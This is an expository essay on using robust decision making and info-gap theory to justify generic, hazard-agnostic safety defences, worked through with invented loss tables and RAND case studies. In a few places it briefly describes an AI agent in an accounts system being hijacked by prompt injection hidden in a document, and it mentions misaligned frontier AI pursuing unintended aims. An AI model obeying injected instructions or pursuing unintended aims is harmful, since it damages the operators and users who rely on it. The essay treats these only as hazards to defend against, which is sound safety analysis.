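# Robust decision-making and info-gap theory as justification for hazard-agnostic safety measures

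## Listed hazards, generic defences and the main decision rules

Robust decision making and info-gap theory are methods for choosing between options when nobody has trustworthy probabilities for what may happen. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed robust decision making, which uses computer simulation to test each option against many possible futures and find where it fails. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim devised info-gap theory, which ranks options by how wrong an estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Both methods developed in applied fields such as engineering, water planning and climate policy.

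Safety engineers face a version of the same problem. They can design defences against dangers they have identified, but some accidents come from dangers that nobody identified. For those, they have to rely on measures that limit harm whatever its cause, which take money that could have been spent on known dangers. People disagree about whether robust decision-making or info-gap theory can justify the expense. Much of the disagreement arises because a safety analysis begins with a list of identified hazards.

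### How a safety analysis lists hazards

A hazard is a condition or chain of events that could lead to harm, such as a corroded gas pipe on an oil platform. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2022), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, sets out the usual order of work, in which the operator first finds the hazards that could lead to a major accident and can then act to manage them. For the corroded pipe, the operator would schedule inspections and install a gas detector and a shut-off valve.

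Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave this practice a formal shape. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s* therefore comes with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

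A scenario that is missing from the list has no probability and no damage figure, and no engineer designs a defence against it.

Engineers have systematic ways to identify hazards for the list. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through the drawings of a plant one section at a time. For each flow, pressure or temperature, the team asks what might make it absent, or higher or lower than intended, and what would happen then. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each part, such as a valve or pump, ask how it could break, and trace the effects. Both methods depend on someone on the team recognising a possible cause when prompted.

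Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and warn that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees a complete list. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, report that studies checking after an incident whether the analysis had predicted it commonly find that only roughly half of the important scenarios had been listed. This figure may understate how complete the lists were, because studies that start from incidents leave out hazards that a team listed and then kept under control. Park, Pasman and Rogers also all worked on the 2017 paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Even so, a chemical plant is a fairly favourable case for listing hazards, because its design is documented and its physics is well understood.

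Hazards are harder to list for AI systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the paper, safety assurance always begins by setting the scope of the system and identifying its hazards, yet it remains unclear which hazardous events developers should list for a frontier model. Work on such cases has so far concentrated on catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and on dangerous capabilities such as help with chemical or biological weapons. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a full list before operation as infeasible, because developers discover new capabilities and risks only once they test a system in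 conditions close to real use.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, by the type of risk they address. Of these, 170 (81%) test for predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts known to get round a model's refusals. Another 33 search for new instances of a risk that people already understand in outline. Five test for problems that machine learning researchers have documented but safety testers seldom check, and two look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. These counts measure testers' attention and can't be used to work out how many hazards remain unlisted, but they suggest that a good score on current benchmarks is weak evidence about unlisted hazards.

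Nuclear engineers met the same complaint decades ago. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accident risks. The critic argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the worrying scenarios are the ones the analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this as a point about risk analysis but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. They reasoned that the alternatives also have unlisted scenarios, so the existence of such scenarios is no reason to prefer one option over another.

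Their reply also matters for safety spending. An incomplete list of hazards justifies buying a measure that works regardless of the cause only if that measure does better than the alternatives when an unlisted hazard occurs.

### Targeted and generic defences

A listed hazard is one that a safety analysis names, and any other hazard is unlisted. A targeted defence is a measure designed against one listed hazard. A generic, or hazard-agnostic, defence is meant to limit harm whatever its cause.

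Winter tyres are a targeted defence against skidding on ice and snow. A seat belt is a generic defence, as it holds the driver in place whether the car left the road because of ice, a burst tyre, a wasp behind the windscreen or a hazard that no road-safety engineer had listed.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, work in its accounts system. One listed hazard is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the agent follows them. A filter trained to spot hidden instructions is a targeted defence. A generic defence is to let the agent work only on a copy of the accounts, with no power to make payments, and have a person approve the changes before they take effect. This limits the loss if an attacker has hijacked the agent, but also if the agent has misread a date or behaved in a way its developers never foresaw.

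A defence can limit one type of harm "whatever its cause" and still do nothing about other types. A seat belt limits injury from a collision but does not protect a driver from exhaust fumes in a closed garage. Having an agent work on a copy of the accounts protects the originals, but the agent can still leak any salaries it can read in the copy.

Ecologists have argued over a similar division of money. Wintle, Runge and Bekessy (2010), in *Allocating monitoring effort in the face of unknown unknowns*, compare targeted monitoring, which scientists design to test stated hypotheses, with surveillance monitoring, which records many things in case one of them shows an alarming trend. Their best example of surveillance is a Tasmanian survey in which observers had counted mammals by spotlight along roadsides since 1975, partly to monitor threatened species and partly to help regulate harvests. Nobody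 had designed the survey to study disease, but when a facial tumour disease emerged among Tasmanian devils, researchers used its counts to link the disease to a fall in the population, and could act without waiting for a new study.

Critics of surveillance reply that no monitoring programme is certain to catch the unexpected, and that conservation money is short. Targeted studies can also lead to unplanned discoveries. A study of how tree-felling and herbicide affected nutrients in the Hubbard Brook watershed later allowed the same scientists to connect sulphur dioxide emissions with sulphate in the rain. Wintle and colleagues conclude that surveillance may be defensible provided that it is more likely than a targeted design to reveal unknown phenomena, and that the discoveries are worth substantially more than what the targeted design would deliver. Monitoring warns of harm without limiting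 it, but a generic defence can be judged by the same two comparisons, namely how often it helps where a targeted defence would not and how much that help is worth.

### Three kinds of ignorance

How hard those comparisons are depends on what people do not know. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, two terms that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Casino operators, for example, cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but they know the chance of its landing in each slot. Under uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Residents of a riverside town with no flood records know that the river may flood, but not how often.

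Wintle and colleagues add a condition beyond Knight's scheme, which they call genuine surprise, in which people know neither the probabilities nor the possibilities. Kaplan and Garrick give an example from Los Angeles, where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked the man whether it was risky to reach in for his mail, he would have said of course not. The thought of a snake had never occurred to him, so he had no estimate of its probability, not even a low one. The people who put the snake there knew about it, so whether a hazard is unlisted depends on who makes the list.

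The term "deep uncertainty" partly overlaps with this scheme. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), the RAND study that set out robust decision making for long-term policy, applies the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of three things: the models of how the main driving forces interact, the probability distributions for the key variables, and how to value the outcomes. RAND's current description of the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, keeps the same three parts. For safety measures, the models and probabilities matter most, since people who dispute the value of a defence usually agree that the accident would be bad.

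The definition clearly covers missing probabilities, but it fits hazards that nobody has thought of less well. An analyst's model may be wrong because it omits a hazard, and Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy tuned to a best guess, or to well-understood risks, may fail when a surprise arrives. However, a technique for handling disputed probabilities does not necessarily handle a possibility that the analysis leaves out.

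Possibilities nobody has thought of are hard to plan for. When people have a list of possibilities but no probabilities, they can at least test each option against each item. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared that it might set off a reaction through the whole atmosphere, and they calculated that it would not. They could not have checked for a catastrophic effect that none of them had thought of, because they would have had nothing specific to calculate.

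### Four rules applied to one table

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table, with a row for each option, a column for each state of the world, and an entry for the outcome of each option in each state. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that the standard rules for choosing all require a completed table. The decision-maker must already have identified every option worth considering and every contingency that matters.

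The table below describes an operator who can spend a fixed budget on a targeted defence against hazard A, on a generic defence, or on a mixture of both. The numbers are invented and represent losses, say in millions of dollars, including the running cost of the defence.

| Option | No failure | Listed hazard A | Listed hazard B | Unlisted hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted defence | 1 | 5 | 80 | 100 |
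| Generic defence | 6 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Mixed defence | 4 | 18 | 55 | 65 |

The targeted defence has a small loss on an ordinary day and works very well against hazard A. It does badly against hazard B and worse against the unlisted hazard. The generic defence has a larger loss when nothing goes wrong, perhaps because it slows the work down, and it works less well against hazard A, but its loss never exceeds 45.

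If the operator had a probability for every column, they could multiply each loss by its probability, add up each row, and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Some decision theorists hold that this is the right approach even for the last column. Other rules don't require known probabilities. *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum by the mathematician John Milnor, compares several of them. It treats the decision-maker as a player whose opponent is nature, and studies the rules through axioms, which are general properties one might want a rule to have. The table illustrates some of these properties.

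Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The name comes from tables of gains, where the decision-maker maximises the minimum. With losses, the operator finds the largest number in each row and picks the row where that number is smallest. The worst losses are 100 for the targeted defence, 45 for the generic and 65 for the mixed, so maximin picks the generic defence. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of models that combine climate and economy, regards maximin decisions as often too conservative because they rest on the worst case. In this table, the largest loss in every row is the one for the unlisted hazard, so the other nine numbers don't affect the choice.

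The regret of option a in state s is its loss, L(a, s), minus the smallest loss that any option has in s. The smallest losses in the four columns are 1, 5, 40 and 45, and subtracting each from the losses in its column gives the following regrets.

| Option | No failure | Listed hazard A | Listed hazard B | Unlisted hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted defence | 0 | 0 | 40 | 55 | 55 |
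| Generic defence | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Mixed defence | 3 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, here the mixed defence. Cai describes this rule as less conservative than maximin, and the table shows why. If an operator buys the generic defence and then meets hazard A, the 25 given up for unneeded protection counts as regret.

A drawback of minimax regret is that removing one option can reverse its ranking of the others. Suppose the operator learns that the targeted defence is not for sale. The smallest losses in the first two columns rise to 4 and 18, and the largest regret for the generic defence drops from 25 to 12, while that for the mixed defence stays at 20. Minimax regret now picks the generic defence, although nothing about the generic or the mixed defence has changed. People who argue for a generic defence on grounds of regret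 therefore need to justify their choice of alternatives as well as their numbers.

Equal weighting treats every state as equally likely, on the grounds that nobody has reason to think one more likely than another. The operator averages each row, which gives 46.5 for the targeted defence, 35.5 for the mixed and 30.25 for the generic, the lowest of the three.

This result depends on how the analysts divide the hazards into columns. Suppose they study hazard A closely and replace it with five hazards, such as five ways in which the same pump can fail, each with the losses already shown for A. The table then has eight columns. The average loss for the targeted defence falls to 25.75, against 26.75 for the mixed and about 30.1 for the generic, so the rule now selects the targeted defence. The change comes only from the weights, because the unlisted hazard now has an eighth of the total instead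 of a quarter. Under equal weighting, the more finely an analyst divides the listed hazards, the less the missing ones count. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this defect because repeating a column does not change the worst loss or the largest regret.

The remaining rule, robust satisficing, starts from a requirement, the worst result the decision-maker will accept. To satisfice is to choose an option that meets a requirement instead of seeking the best result. Robust satisficing means preferring the option that meets the requirement over the widest range of conditions. Helgeson explains that a decision-maker who sets such a threshold cares most about whether a policy "will do at least this well". If the operator requires a loss of at most 50, the generic defence meets the requirement in all four states. The targeted and mixed defences each meet it in two, when nothing fails and when hazard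 A strikes. An operator who follows this rule therefore buys the generic defence.

A different requirement can reverse the choice. If the operator can bear a loss of only 10, the targeted defence meets the requirement in two states and each of the others in one, so an operator with the same preference would choose the targeted defence. A firm that a medium-sized accident would bankrupt may therefore have reason to concentrate on the hazard it can nearly eliminate. Counting states also has the same weakness as equal weighting, because the count changes when somebody splits one state into several.

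With the table as first drawn, maximin, equal weighting and the requirement of 50 all lead to the generic defence. This agreement depends heavily on one entry, the loss of 45 that the generic defence allows when the unlisted hazard strikes. If that loss were 70, maximin and equal weighting would lead to the mixed defence, and no option would meet the requirement in every state. For hazards A and B, engineers could settle such a figure by testing the defences or studying past accidents. Kaplan and Garrick proposed completing the list with a category called "other" and estimating its frequency partly from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. That record helps to estimate how often an unlisted hazard strikes. But the operator also needs the figures in the last column, the damage such a hazard would do under each of the three defences, and it is unclear how to estimate them before anyone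 can say what the hazard is.

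## The case for robust decision making: test options against many futures

The operator's loss table has four columns because someone chose four states of the world. Analysts who use robust decision making (RDM) have a computer build a much larger table, often with thousands of columns, each representing one combination of assumptions about how the world works. They search it for the conditions under which each option fails, without first deciding which column is most likely.

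### Planning without an agreed forecast

Planners commonly settle on a best estimate of the future and choose the plan that does best if that estimate is right. Such a plan may prove "brittle against surprise", as Lempert and colleagues put it, because tuning it to one forecast usually means giving up protection that is needed only if the forecast is wrong.

Long-range forecasts have a poor record. Lempert, Popper and Bankes describe a panel of experts who predicted in 1964 that there would be mining on the Moon and control of regional weather by 2000. Seven of the panel's eight specific projections for 2000 did not come true as the experts had conceived them.

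People who share a decision may disagree about the forecast, and an analysis that needs an agreed forecast can end in deadlock before they discuss any plan. They may still be able to agree on a plan without settling the forecast, if each of them can see that the plan does tolerably well under their own assumptions.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from the American debate over terrorism insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers dropped terrorism cover for commercial property, and Congress responded with a federal guarantee against very large losses. When Congress began to debate renewing the guarantee in 2007, one concern was whether it would save taxpayers money. That depended partly on how much a future Congress would pay to uninsured owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed that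 Congress would pay them nothing, and estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money.

RAND analysts varied this payment from nothing to the full uninsured loss, along with 16 other uncertain quantities, and ran their model over thousands of combinations. Whether the guarantee saved money depended mainly on the size of the payment and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and it saved money over a wide range of both. Members of Congress could therefore disagree about how likely such an attack was and still support renewal. Congress renewed the guarantee. RAND's researchers say their analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though Congress might have voted the same way without it.

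### The steps of an analysis

The 2013 brief by Lempert and colleagues also describes a water plan that went through the whole procedure. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in southern California, drew up a long-range plan that relied on a 75% increase in groundwater use and a 600% increase in recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency re-examine it.

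Decision-makers and analysts first frame the decision by listing what the decision-makers want, what they could do and what they don't know. In their 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues sort these items under four letters: X for uncertainties outside the decision-makers' control, L for the policy levers they can use, M for the measures they use to judge results, and R for the relationships that connect the other three. For the water agency, future rainfall was an X, investment in recycling was an L, and the combined cost of supply and shortages was an M.

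The analysts then build a computer simulation of those relationships. They use it to trace what would follow from each set of assumptions, including ones they doubt, whereas forecasters want a model accurate enough to give one right answer. Lempert, Popper and Bankes advise analysts to err on the side of including futures that may turn out to be impossible, because they can remove those later but can't learn from futures they never simulated.

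Next, analysts run each option under many combinations of assumptions. RAND ran the agency's 2005 plan under 200 combinations. The agency counted a run as a failure if the total cost was at least 20% above the best estimate, and the plan failed in about 120 of the 200 runs.

Scenario discovery is a statistical search through the stored runs for a short description of what the failures have in common. Analysts look for ranges of a few variables that cover most of the failures and few of the successes. In the water study, three of the six uncertain quantities mattered, and only in combination. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into the aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If any of these conditions was absent, the plan did reasonably well. The managers could plan for that specific combination,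 whereas "a drier climate" would have been too vague to plan for in the same way.

The analysts and managers then revised the plan and tested it again. In one version, the agency took the same first steps but checked every five years and took corrective action if the gap between projected supply and demand had passed a set threshold. Analysts call a plan with such built-in adjustments adaptive, and this one failed in about 30 runs. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years. That plan failed in 25 runs. Adopting every improvement on the list would have removed nearly all the failures, but that plan was the hardest to carry out.

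The number of runs in which a plan fails depends on the range analysts chose for each variable, so a plan that fails in 25 of 200 runs does not have a one-in-eight chance of failing. A wider range of rainfall would have given a different count. Counting the columns of a loss table has the same problem, and some philosophers doubt that meeting a requirement in more futures is a good reason to choose an option at all. The results of scenario discovery are less affected, because a plan that fails under a certain combination of dry conditions does so no matter how many runs include those conditions.

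### Small regret over a wide range of futures

The water agency judged its plans against a fixed cost limit, whereas Lempert, Popper and Bankes define robustness through regret. They call a strategy robust if it has small regret over a wide range of plausible futures, by several measures of value. They calculate regret separately for each measure because people who care mainly about income and people who care mainly about the environment may rank the same results differently, and a robust strategy should satisfy both. Analysts can also divide the regret by the best result available, because falling $100 short matters more if the best option would have earned $200 than if it would have earned $1 million.

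Minimax regret, by contrast, uses only the largest regret of each option. Lempert and colleagues worry that this can make the choice too sensitive to improbable events with severe consequences. They instead look at the whole pattern of regrets and ask decision-makers whether the futures with large regrets are plausible enough to guard against.

The definition doesn't fix how small the regret must be, and that choice matters a lot when judging the operator's three defences. The table below gives the number of states, out of four, in which each defence meets various requirements.

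| Requirement | Targeted defence | Generic defence | Mixed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of at most 50 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Regret of at most 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Regret of at most 20 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Regret of at most 25 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With a regret limit of 20, the mixed defence meets the requirement in all four states. The generic defence misses it when hazard A strikes, because it then loses 25 more than the targeted defence. With a fixed loss limit of 50, only the generic defence meets the requirement in every state. The difference between the two limits is clearest for the unlisted hazard, where the mixed defence loses 65 and the best defence loses 45. The mixed defence therefore breaks the loss limit but meets the regret limit, since its regret is only 20. A firm that a loss of 65 would ruin has reason to use a fixed loss limit, because it would be ruined even though its result was within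 20 of the best available. A firm that can absorb the loss but has to justify its spending afterwards may reasonably prefer to limit regret.

The mixed defence also leads by a narrow margin. It is the sole winner only for regret limits from 20 up to just below 25, and the generic defence does best at a limit of 10. As with minimax regret, the result depends on which options are compared. Without the targeted defence, the generic and mixed defences tie at a limit of 20. An analyst who reports that an option is robust should therefore state the limit they used and the alternatives they considered.

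### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, used regret to assess whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax alone or add a subsidy for low-emission energy technology. Economic theory favours the tax alone unless markets fail in some way. They suspected such a failure because early adopters of a new technology help others without being paid for it. Their purchases help bring the price down, and their experience shows others how well the technology works.

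To study this, they built an agent-based model, a simulation of many separate decision-makers, called agents. The agents were producers who chose among energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions. They differed in how they weighed cost against performance and in how much risk they would accept. They learned about a technology by asking other agents who had used it, and its price could fall as more of them bought it.

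The model had over 40 parameters, and nobody knew the right values for many of them. Robalino and Lempert searched for combinations of values that were consistent with energy use, emissions and market shares in 1995, and in which no new technology grew from 1% to 50% of the market in under 20 years. They found 1,611, with yearly emissions during the twenty-first century ranging from about 1 billion to over 30 billion tons of carbon.

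With so many parameters, the authors could not examine every combination of policy and future. They used a regression on the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters most affected the market share of low-emission technology in 2045, and concentrated on four:

- how quickly its price fell with use
- how much agents learned from one another
- how widely their preferences varied
- how strongly they disliked risk

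They added a fifth parameter, the economic damage from climate change. They then compared the policies over a grid of values for these five, holding the other parameters at their averages.

The policies were adaptive. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but fell back to its starting level if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy started at 40% of the cost of the technology. It ended permanently once low-emission technology had passed half the market, or if the technology had not reached a fifth after 15 years. Each policy's regret was the shortfall in the present value of economic output from 1995 to 2045, compared with the best policy for the same parameter values.

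The tax alone did best where agents were similar, learned little from one another and saw prices fall only slightly. Where these effects were larger, the combination of tax and subsidy did best. The subsidy alone was never viable. The combined policy also gained ground when agents were either very tolerant of risk or very averse to it. Risk-tolerant agents would have adopted the technology anyway, so a subsidy sped them up at little cost. Among very cautious agents, a few bad early experiences could stall adoption for years, and a subsidy helped get it started.

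Robalino and Lempert calculated how likely these conditions would have to be for the combined policy to be the better choice, rather than estimating how likely they were. The combined policy was better if there was at least about a one-in-three chance (odds of 1 to 2) that the wider benefits of early adoption were important. Two people who put that chance at 40% and 90% could therefore support the same policy.

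The authors then looked for counter-examples in about 5,000 more combinations drawn from the full range of parameters. In some, the tax alone did better, for example where agents did not learn at all or where the price of energy had no effect on economic growth. In others, the results varied too much from run to run to tell whether it did.

They called their models and data "very crude", and they could not match the learning in the model to any real data. The combined policy had done less well in an earlier version of the model, where climate damage depended on each year's emissions instead of the carbon built up in the atmosphere. Running one model thousands of times tests its parameters but not its structure, which is a serious limitation of the method. Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend using several models where experts disagree about how a system works, though this takes more work.

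### Choosing which failures to accept

Even after several rounds of revision, an option will usually still fail in some futures. The 2003 study by Lempert and colleagues, which compared policies for limiting pollution over a century of economic growth, shows how RDM analysts deal with these failures. A policy of holding emissions per unit of output constant looked robust until a computer search found the future in which it had the highest regret. In that future, cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and the policy wrecked their economies. Lempert and colleagues therefore capped the yearly cost at 1% of output and named the new version Safety Valve.

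They tested Safety Valve in 2,278 futures, and it had high regret in 51 of them. In those 51, the best alternative was a policy that enforced looser targets whatever they cost. To choose between the two, the authors let φ stand for the odds of any one of the 51 bad futures relative to any one of the 2,227 others. The expected regret of policy *j* is then

E(j) = [2227 × G(j) + φ × 51 × B(j)] / (2227 + φ × 51)

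where G(j) is its average regret in the futures where Safety Valve does well and B(j) its average regret in those where it does badly. The alternative became the better choice only when φ reached nearly 10. At φ = 10, the chance that one of the bad futures occurs is about 19%, compared with about 2% if all the futures are equally likely. The authors describe this procedure as consistent with Bayesian theory, in which people attach probabilities to their beliefs. They use probabilities only at the end, when one comparison is left to settle, and they leave the judgement to the people who must decide.

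They also asked a panel of RAND colleagues to think of surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. The panel suggested a technological leap, a global epidemic and a generation that cared nothing for the environment. The authors added each of these to the model, and Safety Valve still did well in most futures, although the technological leap lowered the critical odds from nearly 10 to about 5. They conceded that a better process, or more time, would probably have produced surprises that did call the policy into question.

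RDM therefore exposes weaknesses and trade-offs, but its developers do not claim that it determines the best strategy. They accept that it may give no definitive answer, that every analysis leaves some futures and options unexplored, and that some futures may offer no good option. They also say that the method is most vulnerable to error when the set of futures is not diverse enough. It is less clear how much RDM improves decisions in practice. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019), which works through the tax and subsidy example again, lists a fuller evaluation of the method's impact among the remaining tasks.

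### How the method could support a generic defence

Suppose the company with an AI agent in its accounts system commissions an RDM analysis. The analysts could simulate the agent's work while varying how often it receives hidden instructions, how many of them the filter catches, how often the agent makes its own mistakes, and how many changes staff must approve each day. The filter would do badly in futures where the agent's own mistakes caused most of the harm. Having the agent work on a copy, with a person approving each change, could limit losses in those futures as well. It might still fail if staff had so many changes to approve that they stopped reading them. If the analysts found that weakness through scenario discovery, the company could cap the number of changes per day and run the test again.

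Such an analysis could also help people with different fears agree. One manager may worry about attackers and another about the agent's own errors, but both can support requiring human approval if it does well under each manager's assumptions.

The analysts could even include harmful changes with no stated cause, and work out how likely they would have to be before a generic defence was worth adopting. If, in the operator's loss table, either nothing fails or the unlisted hazard strikes with probability *u*, the expected loss is (1 − u) + 100u for the targeted defence and 6(1 − u) + 45u for the generic one. The generic defence has the lower expected loss when *u* is above one in twelve, or about 8%. If there is also a 10% chance of hazard A, the threshold rises to nearly 12%. The operator then only needs to judge whether the probability of the unlisted hazard is above or below the threshold.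 But if the generic defence allowed a loss of 70 instead of 45, the threshold even without hazard A would be one in seven, or about 14%.

Lempert has since restated the case for the method in terms that suit safety spending. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, again uses the tax and subsidy example, and argues that people should manage uncertainty through their choice of action instead of relying on science to reduce it all. By the same reasoning, a company that cannot identify more hazards can still restrict what its agent can change. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, starts from the premise that experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised", and recommends using several models, learning as events unfold and working out robust solutions with the people concerned.

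The emphasis on learning sometimes favours monitoring and adjustment over a generic defence. The water agency could avoid about three-quarters of its failures this way without changing its initial investments. Similarly, the company might do better with a filter, a log of everything the agent does and a rule for suspending it when something looks wrong. This works only if people can notice the harm and respond before it becomes serious. A water shortage builds up over years, but an agent with access to payments could empty an account in seconds. The case for a permanent restriction is strongest where harm would arrive too quickly for people to respond.

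## The case for info-gap theory: maximise the error a choice can tolerate

Before RDM analysts run a simulation, they have to choose a range for each uncertain quantity, and the number of failures they find depends on those ranges. Info-gap theory doesn't require these ranges. The decision-maker starts with a best guess and a requirement, then prefers the option that can tolerate the largest error in the guess and still meet the requirement.

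Yakov Ben-Haim, of the Technion in Israel, developed the theory from earlier work on mechanical reliability, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. An engineer may have a fair estimate of the load on a beam but little idea how far a storm could exceed it. The engineer can still calculate how much extra load each design would bear. An "info-gap" is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide reliably. Ben-Haim (2019) recommends the theory where knowledge will be much better next year but the decision can't wait, or where the processes involved are changing in poorly understood ways. He thinks people who have correct and complete probabilities don't need it.

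### Measuring how wrong an estimate can be

An info-gap analysis combines a requirement, such as a maximum loss, with a model and a description of the uncertainty. The model gives the result of each option for any value of an uncertain quantity *u*. The description of the uncertainty starts from the best guess at *u*, called the nominal estimate and written û.

Around û the analyst draws a family of sets, U(h, û), where *h* is the horizon of uncertainty. At h = 0 the set contains only û. As *h* grows the sets widen, and each contains all the smaller ones. A common choice is to measure the error as a fraction of the estimate:

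U(h, û) = {u : |u − û| ≤ hû}, for h ≥ 0

If h = 0.5, the estimate may be off by up to 50% in either direction. The analyst sets no upper limit on *h*, because they don't claim to know the worst case. They also attach no probabilities to the values inside a set. Infinitely many probability distributions are consistent with the same set, so Technion (2015) describes it as a mistake to assume that all values in the set are equally likely, as people used to thinking in probabilities often do.

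The robustness of option *a* is the largest horizon at which every value in the set still meets the requirement. For a loss limit Lc, this is

ĥ(a, Lc) = max {h : L(a, u) ≤ Lc for every u in U(h, û)}

An option that would break the limit even if the estimate were right has zero robustness. The uncertain quantity can be a single number, a list of numbers, a curve or a probability distribution. For example, an engineer who trusts the middle of an estimated distribution but not its tails can ask how wrong the tails could be before the chance of failure became too high.

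Suppose an operator expects one harmful event a year (û = 1) but has little confidence in that estimate. A targeted defence costs 1 million a year to run, and each event then causes a loss of 9 million. A generic defence costs 8 million a year but limits the loss from each event to 4 million. With u events a year, the yearly losses in millions are 1 + 9u for the targeted defence and 8 + 4u for the generic one. (These numbers are invented and separate from the earlier loss table.) If the estimate is right, the targeted defence looks better, with a yearly loss of 10 million rather than 12 million.

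At horizon *h*, the worst value in the set is u = 1 + h. Putting this into the two loss formulas and solving for *h* gives

ĥ(targeted) = (Lc − 10)/9 and ĥ(generic) = (Lc − 12)/4

or zero where the result would be negative.

| Loss limit (millions) | Robustness of targeted defence | Robustness of generic defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 13.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.11 | 2.0 |

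With a limit of 12, the targeted defence can cope with 22% more events than the operator expects, while the generic defence can't cope with any more than expected. With a limit of 20, the targeted defence can cope with up to 2.11 events a year and the generic defence with up to 3.

Robustness falls as the limit becomes stricter, and every option has zero robustness when the limit equals the loss the operator predicts for it. Ben-Haim concludes that ranking options by their predicted results is "unreliable and irresponsible" under deep uncertainty. But zero robustness at the predicted loss counts no more against the option with the best prediction than against the others. It is a reason to compare options over a range of limits.

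### Why the preference reverses

The operator should prefer the targeted defence if the loss limit is below 13.6 million and the generic defence if it is above. At 1.4 events a year the operator loses 13.6 million with either defence, so the two tolerate the same error at that limit. Each further event costs 9 million under the targeted defence but only 4 million under the generic one.

This reversal is the theory's argument for generic defences. An operator who can bear a loss somewhat above the best prediction has a reason to accept an expected loss 2 million higher, because the generic defence will still be good enough if the estimate is badly wrong. The same reasoning favours the targeted defence for an operator with a tight limit on losses, so info-gap theory supports generic defences only for people who can accept a modest result.

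Preferences can also reverse because people know less about one option than about another. Ben-Haim calls this an innovation dilemma and illustrates it with two designs for a type of electric switch in which a part must move at least a certain distance. On the best estimates, the part moves 6 units in the new design and 3 in the established one, but the likely error in the stiffness estimate is three times as large for the new design. The new design is more robust if the required distance is above 2.4 units, and the established one is more robust below that.

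Ben-Haim applies the same reasoning without numbers to the control of nuclear weapons. One system relies mainly on human observation, communication and decision. A newer one makes heavy use of automated sensors and artificial intelligence, with people still involved, and experts predict that it will be safer and work better. If the existing system meets the requirements by a wide margin, Ben-Haim would keep it, because the new one is less well understood. If it barely meets them, the new system is the more robust choice. Since nobody can calculate a horizon of uncertainty here, he suggests judging each system by five qualities:

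- resilience, or quick recovery of critical functions
- redundancy, or having several ways to do the same job
- flexibility in the short term
- adaptiveness over longer periods
- comprehensiveness, or taking account of technology, organisation and culture together

Several of these qualities are familiar features of generic defences, but they can conflict. Redundant safety locks on a weapon make an accidental explosion less likely, but any one of them may jam when the weapon is meant to work. Ben-Haim gives no formula for trading one quality against another.

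Even with numbers, the ranking depends on what the analyst treats as uncertain. The operator treated the loss of 4 million per event under the generic defence as known. If that figure may be wrong by the same fraction as the number of events, the worst loss becomes 8 + 4(1 + h)², and the generic defence's robustness at a limit of 20 drops from 2.0 to 0.73, below the targeted defence's 1.11. If the operator also doubts the 9 million figure for the targeted defence, that defence's robustness drops to 0.45 and the generic defence leads again. An operator who has tested one defence much more thoroughly than the other could reasonably treat the two figures differently.

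In *Choosing ecosystem service investments that are robust to uncertainty across multiple parameters*, Chisholm and Wintle (2012) compared conserving native vegetation in South Africa with planting pine for timber when future carbon and water prices were uncertain. When they assumed equal relative uncertainty in both prices, conservation was preferable above a certain minimum return and the plantation below it. When they allowed the carbon price to be much more uncertain than the water price, conservation became the more robust investment. They advise analysts who assume equal uncertainty to justify doing so.

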